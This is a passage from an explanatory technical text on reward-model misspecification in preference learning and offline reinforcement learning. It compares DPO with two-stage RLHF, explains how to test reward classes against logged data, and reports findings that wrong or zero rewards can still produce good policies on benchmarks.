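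The other measure of accuracy is whether the model generates the right answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as law and chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on the separate dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on data from the same benchmark, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Neither measure is the average latent reward, and the tests don't include two-stage training, so we can't tell from them how close AuxDPO comes to the two-stage solution.

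### Which class is wrong decides which method wins

The three-response example has a correct reward class and a restricted policy class. Shi and colleagues analyse all four combinations of correct or restricted reward and policy classes, assuming unlimited data. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class does not contain it |
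|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r* | Both methods find the optimal policy | Two-stage learning finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may not |
| Reward class does not contain r* | DPO finds the optimal policy, and two-stage learning may not | Either method can win |

If both classes are wrong but allow the same reward differences, learning with or without a reward model returns equally good policies, because both methods fit the same functions to the same comparisons. If one class is larger than the other, the larger class doesn't guarantee the better policy. Shi and colleagues construct some problems where one method does better and some where the other does.

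The three-response example can illustrate every case. Let the restricted reward class contain only the functions (w, −w, 0), and keep the unbalanced comparisons and β = 1. The average rewards are then:

| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tables | All policies | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| All tables | One parameter | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| Restricted | All policies | 1.87 | 2.58 |
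| Restricted | One parameter | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Subtracting the KL penalty from these figures doesn't change which method is better in any row.

For language models, Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be wrong than a reward class of the same size. A reward model only has to score complete responses, while a policy chooses one token at a time. The ideal probability of each token depends on the reward of every possible completion of the response and on that completion's probability under the reference policy. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, just as it can produce a complicated value function.

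They tested the theory with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used another model of the same size to provide the true reward. They restricted the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and the reward class by training only the last layers of the reward model. Two-stage learning did better with the true reward and a restricted policy, and DPO did better with a restricted reward model and a full policy. When they restricted both, two-stage learning did worse, which they attribute to the weakness of the reward model.

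Both methods generated new responses during these experiments, which therefore test the role of the two classes but not learning from a fixed log. Shi and colleagues also construct a problem with a restricted policy class where a version of DPO does worse than two-stage learning, even though it collects new comparisons as it learns.

### A disputed condition for equivalence

When both classes are correct and data are unlimited, the analysis of Shi and colleagues makes DPO and two-stage learning equivalent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is their name for the two-stage method. They argue that the equivalence holds only if, for every pair in the data, the optimal two-stage policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one:

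log( π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected) ) > −(reward difference)/β

This can easily fail. Suppose the reference policy chooses the better of two responses 10% of the time, the true reward difference is 1 and β = 1. The optimal penalised policy then chooses the better response only about 23% of the time.

However, DPO finds the same policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better response 73% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the better response's implicit reward is exactly 1 higher, which again gives that response a probability of 23%. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. They argue that the objectives differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy shifts further towards the preferred response. That is true for a single recorded choice, but not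 for a large set in which 27% of choices favour the worse response.

If each pair has only one recorded choice and the policy class is completely flexible, DPO pushes the difference between the two responses' implied rewards towards infinity. An equally flexible reward model fitted by maximum likelihood would do the same if its values were unbounded, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by assuming that every reward function in the class stays between 0 and r_max.

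When the condition fails for a pair, the penalised objective itself favours the response that people rejected. Yang and colleagues found that this happened for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct and β = 0.1. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, changes the objective to reward the policy directly for favouring preferred responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers, it won 26.6% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger, 27.6% against 17.2%, when they first trained the reference policy on rejected responses from 20% of the data. These results support changing the objective when the reference policy is poor, but they aren't evidence that DPO misestimates the reward.

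### Correct classes can still need different amounts of data

With a limited log, one method may need more comparisons even if both classes are correct. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, where the reward of the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity. A policy has to account for the value of the second token when it chooses the first, which can make all d features matter. With the weights for the second token known, the average squared errors in reward differences are of order

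k · log(d)/n for a reward model, and d/n for DPO

where n is the number of comparisons. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, setting constants to one gives 69/n and 1,000/n, so DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error.

Achieving the smaller error requires searching over all sets of k features, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A standard method that avoids this search guarantees only an error of order √(k · log(d)/n). That is smaller than d/n when n is below about d²/(k · log d), or 14,500 comparisons in the example. But the proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², about a million comparisons. With that many comparisons, the faster method's guarantee is worse than d/n, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the exhaustive search.

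The advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, the formula gives reward learning an advantage of only about two to three times for 1,000 features. The theorem doesn't directly cover responses of three or more tokens, though the researchers expect the same effect.

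In the experiments, GPT-2 Large was trained both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, on the same sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Some sets compared which response was better, and others which was safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both tasks.

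## Checking a reward class against the logs

The guarantees in the previous sections depend on how close the chosen class comes to the truth, which an analyst can partly test on the log. The usual first check is the squared error on held-out records, but this is a weak test of realizability. For example, of the two wrong functions for the two-banner log, f1 overestimates both banners by 0.05, while f2 is exact on A and overestimates B by 0.49. Their expected squared errors on held-out visits are 0.2516 and 0.2515. Noise in the clicks accounts for 0.2491 of each, so misspecification makes up only about 1% of the total, and the analyst doesn't know how much of the error is noise.

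Click data can sometimes reveal misfit, because the variance of a click never exceeds 0.25. A squared error reliably above 0.25 cannot come from noise alone, and with 10,000 held-out visits both functions would usually exceed 0.25 by several standard errors. This test works here only because visitors click A half the time. If they clicked it 40% of the time, the noise would be 0.2392, and a function with the same errors as f2 would have a squared error of 0.2416. A correct function could have the same squared error if the clicks were slightly noisier.

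Held-out error is no better for choosing between the two functions, because it favours f2 for the same reason that regression does.

### Average residuals

A residual is the recorded reward minus the prediction. Averaging residuals within each action cancels the noise and leaves the error.

| Banner | Records | Standard error of the click rate | f1's overestimate | f2's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
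| A | 9,900 | 0.005 | 0.05, or 10 standard errors | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0.04 | 0.05, or 1.25 standard errors | 0.49, or 12 standard errors |

The same 10,000 records that could barely separate the functions by squared error now show that f2 is badly wrong about B. The analyst can also reject f1 by a similar number of standard errors, although f1 leads to the right choice. The number of standard errors measures how sure we can be that an error exists. To judge how much harm the error does, the analyst needs its size and uncertainty. f1 overestimates B by 0.05, give or take 0.08, so the overestimate is unlikely to be more than about 0.13, too small to reverse a gap of 0.3 between the banners.

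When there are many situations, the analyst has to average within each combination of situation and action, and each average becomes noisy. If 10,000 records fall evenly into 1,000 combinations, each average uses ten records and has a standard error of up to 0.16. About 50 of the averages will be off by more than two standard errors by chance. Correcting for 1,000 comparisons raises the threshold to about four standard errors, so the check detects only errors above roughly 0.64.

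Larger groups reduce the noise but can hide errors. A common calibration check groups records by their predicted reward and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each group. This check can miss errors among records with the same prediction, a known weakness that Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) describe in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*. Suppose the situation is a number x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true reward is x². The best straight line is flat at 1/3, so every record falls into one group, where the average outcome is also 1/3. The calibration is perfect, even though the prediction is off by 1/3 at x = 0 and by 2/3 at the ends.

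Grouping by x instead can reveal the error, depending on how the analyst splits the records. If the split is at x = 0, both halves average 1/3 and the line passes the check again. Three equal intervals reveal the error, because the middle one averages 0.04 and the outer two each average 0.48.

### Tests that search for leftover signal

With a formal specification test, the analyst doesn't have to choose the groups by hand. *Model Checking for Regressions Based on Weighted Residual Processes* (2026) states the hypothesis for such a test as follows: some function in a given parametric family equals the expected outcome, except in cases with probability zero. The hypothesis does not restrict the noise distribution. If the predictors are the situation and the action, this hypothesis is realizability for the situations and actions that the log can contain.

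If a class is correct, nothing in the situation or action should predict the residuals. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, used this idea to build a family of tests for linear models. They fit a second regression to the residuals, measure how well it predicts them, and use simulation to find how well it would predict them if the linear model were true.

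Janková and colleagues extended the idea to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the log in two and fit the model to each half.
2. On one half, train a flexible method such as a random forest to predict the residuals.
3. Apply the forest to the other half and remove nearly all of the part of its predictions that the model's own features could explain.
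4. Use what remains as weights for the standardised residuals of the second half, and add them up.

If the model is correct, the total approximately follows a standard normal distribution, whichever flexible method the analyst used. Without the third step, small errors in the fitted weights could shift the total enough for the test to reject a correct model. In the x² example, if the rewards are clicks and the forest has learned the shape of the error exactly, the expected total is about 6.3 with 100 records in the second half. Under a correct model, the total would exceed 1.64 only 5% of the time.

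The test can also check a reward model learned from comparisons. If the reward is linear in known features and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the choices follow a logistic regression on the differences in features. A rejection could then mean that the reward class or the logistic link is wrong.

Janková and colleagues also point out that a model with at least as many features as records can, in general, match any set of expected outcomes at the logged points. Such a model can't be misspecified at those points, so they test whether a model with few non-zero weights fits. Similarly, an analyst can't use the logs to reject a reward class that is large enough to fit anything, but its fit doesn't show whether its predictions for new situations are accurate.

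*SPARK* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a function fitted by any method, including forests and neural networks. The test fits the function on one part of the log and computes residuals on the other. A simple version takes a second function of the predictors, subtracts its average, multiplies each residual by the result, and averages the products. This version can miss an error that is uncorrelated with the second function. For example, suppose the reward is 1 when two yes-or-no features agree and 0 otherwise, the four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts 0.5 everywhere. The average residual is zero for each value of either feature, so a check that looks at one feature at a time does not detect the error.

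To cover all directions at once, Liu and colleagues compare pairs of held-out records:

T = average over pairs i ≠ j of (residual_i · residual_j · K(x_i, x_j))

K measures how similar the predictors of the two records are, after subtracting averages. T tends to be large when similar records have residuals of the same sign. A bootstrap, which repeatedly perturbs or resamples the data, shows how large T could be by chance.

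Subtracting the averages makes the test nearly unable to detect an error that is the same for every record. The test would therefore pass f1 and, given enough records, reject f2, as someone choosing between banners would want. It could still reject a function whose error varies between situations but not between actions, even though such an error doesn't affect the choice either.

The held-out part also can't be too large. Every fitted function has some error from limited data, and a large enough test set would detect that error. If the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training records, the theory requires the test set to be much smaller than √n. For 10,000 training records, that means far fewer than 100 test records, which may be too few to detect a rare but serious error.

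### Checking the policy that the model recommends

Errors matter most on the actions the new policy will choose, so the next check reweights the held-out squared errors towards the policy with the highest predicted reward under the model. For f2, that policy always shows B. Under it, f2's average squared error is 0.40 and f1's is 0.16, both including noise. With 100 showings of B, the gap of 0.24 is nearly seven standard errors.

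The analyst can also compare the model's predicted value for its recommended policy with a weighted estimate of the policy's value. f2 predicts 0.69 for "always B", far above the weighted estimate of about 0.2. When there is only one situation, this check is the same as the residual check for B. When there are many, it averages the errors across them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that is 0.3 too high for half the visitors and 0.3 too low for the rest predicts the policy's value correctly but may recommend the wrong banner to many of them. The check also provides no evidence about whether a policy that the model ranks low would have done better.

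### Enlarging the class and choosing between models

Another option is to fit a larger class and see whether the held-out error falls. Replacing f2 with a free table lowers the expected error from 0.2515 to about 0.2491. Both functions are scored on the same clicks, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison. On 10,000 held-out visits the drop is about five standard errors, which is good evidence that f2 was wrong.

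If the larger class doesn't lower the held-out error, the smaller class may still be wrong. A table with 1,000 cells fitted to 10,000 records has about ten records per cell, and estimating each cell from so few records can add as much as 0.025 to the table's squared error. That is ten times the misspecification of f1 or f2, so the larger class could do worse on held-out records even if it contained the true reward and the smaller class didn't.

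An analyst with several candidate models can choose the one whose recommended policy has the highest weighted value. On the two-banner log, this method almost always picks f1, while choosing by held-out squared error picks it about half the time.

Jiang and Xie compare this criterion with ordinary supervised learning, where 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the error rate of any fixed classifier to within 0.014 with 95% probability. For single decisions, importance weighting works in much the same way, with extra noise that depends on coverage. Companies use it, often making a small share of their systems' choices uniformly at random so that the log remains useful for evaluation.

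For long sequences of decisions, the parallel no longer holds because the weights are multiplied together, and a value function's residuals are also hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often evaluate offline methods by running the learned policies in a simulator, and treat a high score as a sign that the method works.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score in a simulator can be misleading evidence about the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard benchmark logs with zero, a separate random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained ordinary offline algorithms on each version and measured how well the resulting policies did under the true reward.

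Fifteen of the logs came from D4RL, a set of benchmarks in which simulated robots have to run forward. The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, averaged over ten training runs. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" logs come from the many policies produced during training.

| Log | Average in the log | Copying the log | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
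|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first log, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward did, and far better ones than copying the recorded actions. A reward class containing only the zero function would have scored 94.0.

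Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for copying. When opening a drawer, it succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero reward, both below the 88% for copying.

Two features of the experiments favour the wrong rewards. For each log and each reward, the researchers tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one with the best true performance in the simulator, which someone with only a log couldn't do. When they used wrong rewards, they also removed the records in which the hopper or walker falls over. On a log from a random hopper policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward, but removing the falls raised the true-reward score to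 18.8, which accounts for most of the difference. On the medium hopper log, the true reward scored 88.1 with the falls removed, so their removal explains less than half of the gap there, and why a zero reward works at all remains unexplained.

### Why a wrong reward can be enough

Pessimism and the way people collect data together explain this result. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to outcomes that the log doesn't contain, so it ranks staying within the log above leaving it, even if every recorded reward is zero. In the hopper log, recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the log for long only by keeping the robot upright. Episodes in the medium log last 457 steps on average, but with zero reward, ATAC kept the hopper upright for an average of 999.7 steps out of 1,000.

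This works only if the learner is pessimistic enough. If negating the rewards makes each step's reward −1 and γ = 0.99, staying within the logged data forever has a value of −100. The learner stays only if it assigns a lower value to leaving. Li and colleagues' version of ATAC allows values as low as −200 in this case.

Their theorem describes the learner as solving a constrained problem: maximise the recorded reward, right or wrong, without ever leaving the states and actions in the log. A log is "positively biased" with error ε if, for every reward in a given class, any solution to this problem has a true value within ε of the best policy's. The class doesn't have to contain the true reward. For a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, with high probability,

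V(best policy) − V(learned policy) ≤ ε + (a constant) · ι

where ι shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. It also limits how likely the learned policy is to leave the log.

The theorem assumes that the log covers both the best policy and the solution of the constrained problem, and that the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1. It also assumes that a policy that very rarely leaves the log cannot earn much more recorded reward than one that never leaves it.

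Li and colleagues give three cases in which the bias is positive. In the first, the recorded reward ranks policies that stay within the logged data in the same order as the true reward. In the second, an optimal policy generated the data, so staying within the data means copying that policy, and any recorded reward works. In the third, which applies to the hopper, policies that stay within the data for a long time are close to optimal.

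The two-banner log has no such bias, because it contains both banners and a learner that stays within it can still choose either. If its rewards were the negated clicks, the learner would choose B and lose 0.3. If the site had only ever shown A, the learner would choose A whatever the rewards were. Good coverage therefore strengthens the guarantee when the reward is right, but it also lets a wrong reward lead the learner to more bad choices.

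### Where the effect disappears

The failures in the table fit this explanation. Every half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so staying within the logged data doesn't favour good running. On the log that mixes medium and expert data, wrong rewards roughly halved the score. The hopper replay log contains many different ways of staying upright, and the agent needed the true reward to pick out the best ones.

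How much the reward affects the score also depends on the algorithm. On the medium walker log, CQL, another widely used method, scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero reward. On the medium hopper log, the reward had almost no effect on the decision transformer, which imitates actions that led to a chosen return and scored between 62.4 and 63.5.

The Meta-World results depend on a change Li and colleagues made to the environment, which was to end each episode when the robot succeeded. The learner treats this ending as staying in the goal state forever. Successful and failed episodes both last 500 steps in the original version, and Li and colleagues say that data from the original version would not generally be positively biased.

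Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on new logs designed for comparing reward models. They recorded agents during training and stopped when the success rate was near 50%. On these logs, a good policy does depend on a good reward. With IQL, which Li and colleagues had also used, the average success rate over eight Meta-World tasks was 86% with the true reward, 10% with zero reward, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards.

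In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already found a similar pattern with a different algorithm. They replaced all rewards with zero or with their average on 17 D4RL tasks. On the medium hopper log, the return was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the average reward. In a maze where the log contained trips to random destinations, replacing the rewards reduced the return from 135 to about 35 or less. For their later tests of reward learning, they kept only the five tasks where uninformative rewards reduced performance by at least about 20% on their scale. They also showed that their algorithm copies the log when the reward is zero. Copying can't explain the results of Li and colleagues on the medium hopper log, where ATAC scored 94.0 and copying scored 53.3.

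Such biases can distort comparisons between reward models. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had 10,000 hopper records with rewards and a million medium-quality ones without. Predicting the missing rewards with a fitted model gave a score of 51.7 when the labelled records came from an expert and 33.4 when they came from a random policy. Assigning every unlabelled record the same minimal reward gave 64.4 and 51.9, respectively. Even a zero reward can do well on medium-quality hopper data, so this comparison doesn't show that constant rewards would be better elsewhere.

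Two applied studies from 2025 had similar results. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* tested a method that learns from patients' labels, and its performance fell significantly only when all the labels were reversed. The researchers suggest that pessimism may explain this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* found that simple labels were sufficient in easy traffic scenes, but that more complex scenes, where the car's view of pedestrians is blocked, required better rewards.

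### Wrong rewards as a baseline

A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the reward class was adequate, or even that the reward affected the result. Li and colleagues propose training the same algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards as well, and estimating the bias of the log as

J_best / (J_best − lowest of the three wrong-reward scores)

where J_best is an estimate of the best achievable score. The bias is infinite if the lowest wrong-reward score reaches J_best. With J_best = 100, the ATAC results give about 12 for the medium hopper log, 1.9 for the hopper replay log and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah log. At 1.7, a result obtained with a learned reward provides some evidence about that reward. At 12 it provides very little.

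The formula requires true scores, which usually come from a simulator. Someone with only a log can still train policies on wrong rewards and compare them. If a zero reward leads to nearly the same policy as the fitted reward, the data and the algorithm's pessimism largely determine the policy, and its success would be little evidence about the reward class. The same effect can preserve bad behavior. Li and colleagues warn that correcting the rewards may not remove social biases in a log, because the learner still tends to stay close to the logged behavior.

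### What the log cannot test

A test can reject a class, but passing is weak evidence that the class is right. f1 passes the residual check on B after 10,000 visits even though it is wrong. To detect its error of 0.05 at three standard errors, the site would need about 580 showings of B, or about 58,000 visits. Passing is even less informative after repeated testing. If a test detects a wrong class 80% of the time and an analyst tries ten wrong classes, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. An analyst who reuses the same held-out records also begins to fit the class to the noise in those records.

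None of these checks can test a reward function on actions that aren't in the log. Two functions that agree on every logged action have the same residuals, held-out error and weighted estimates, however much they differ on other actions. In the earlier dose example, a straight line can exactly fit the average outcomes for one and two pills, so the linear class would pass every check, whatever the true effect of three pills.

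New data can settle the question. The online algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues monitors its own rewards for a drop, but an analyst with a fixed log would have to arrange a trial. If the line were wrong by 0.2 at three pills, about 60 patients on that dose would be enough to detect the error at three standard errors. More patients on one or two pills would not reveal it, however many there were.
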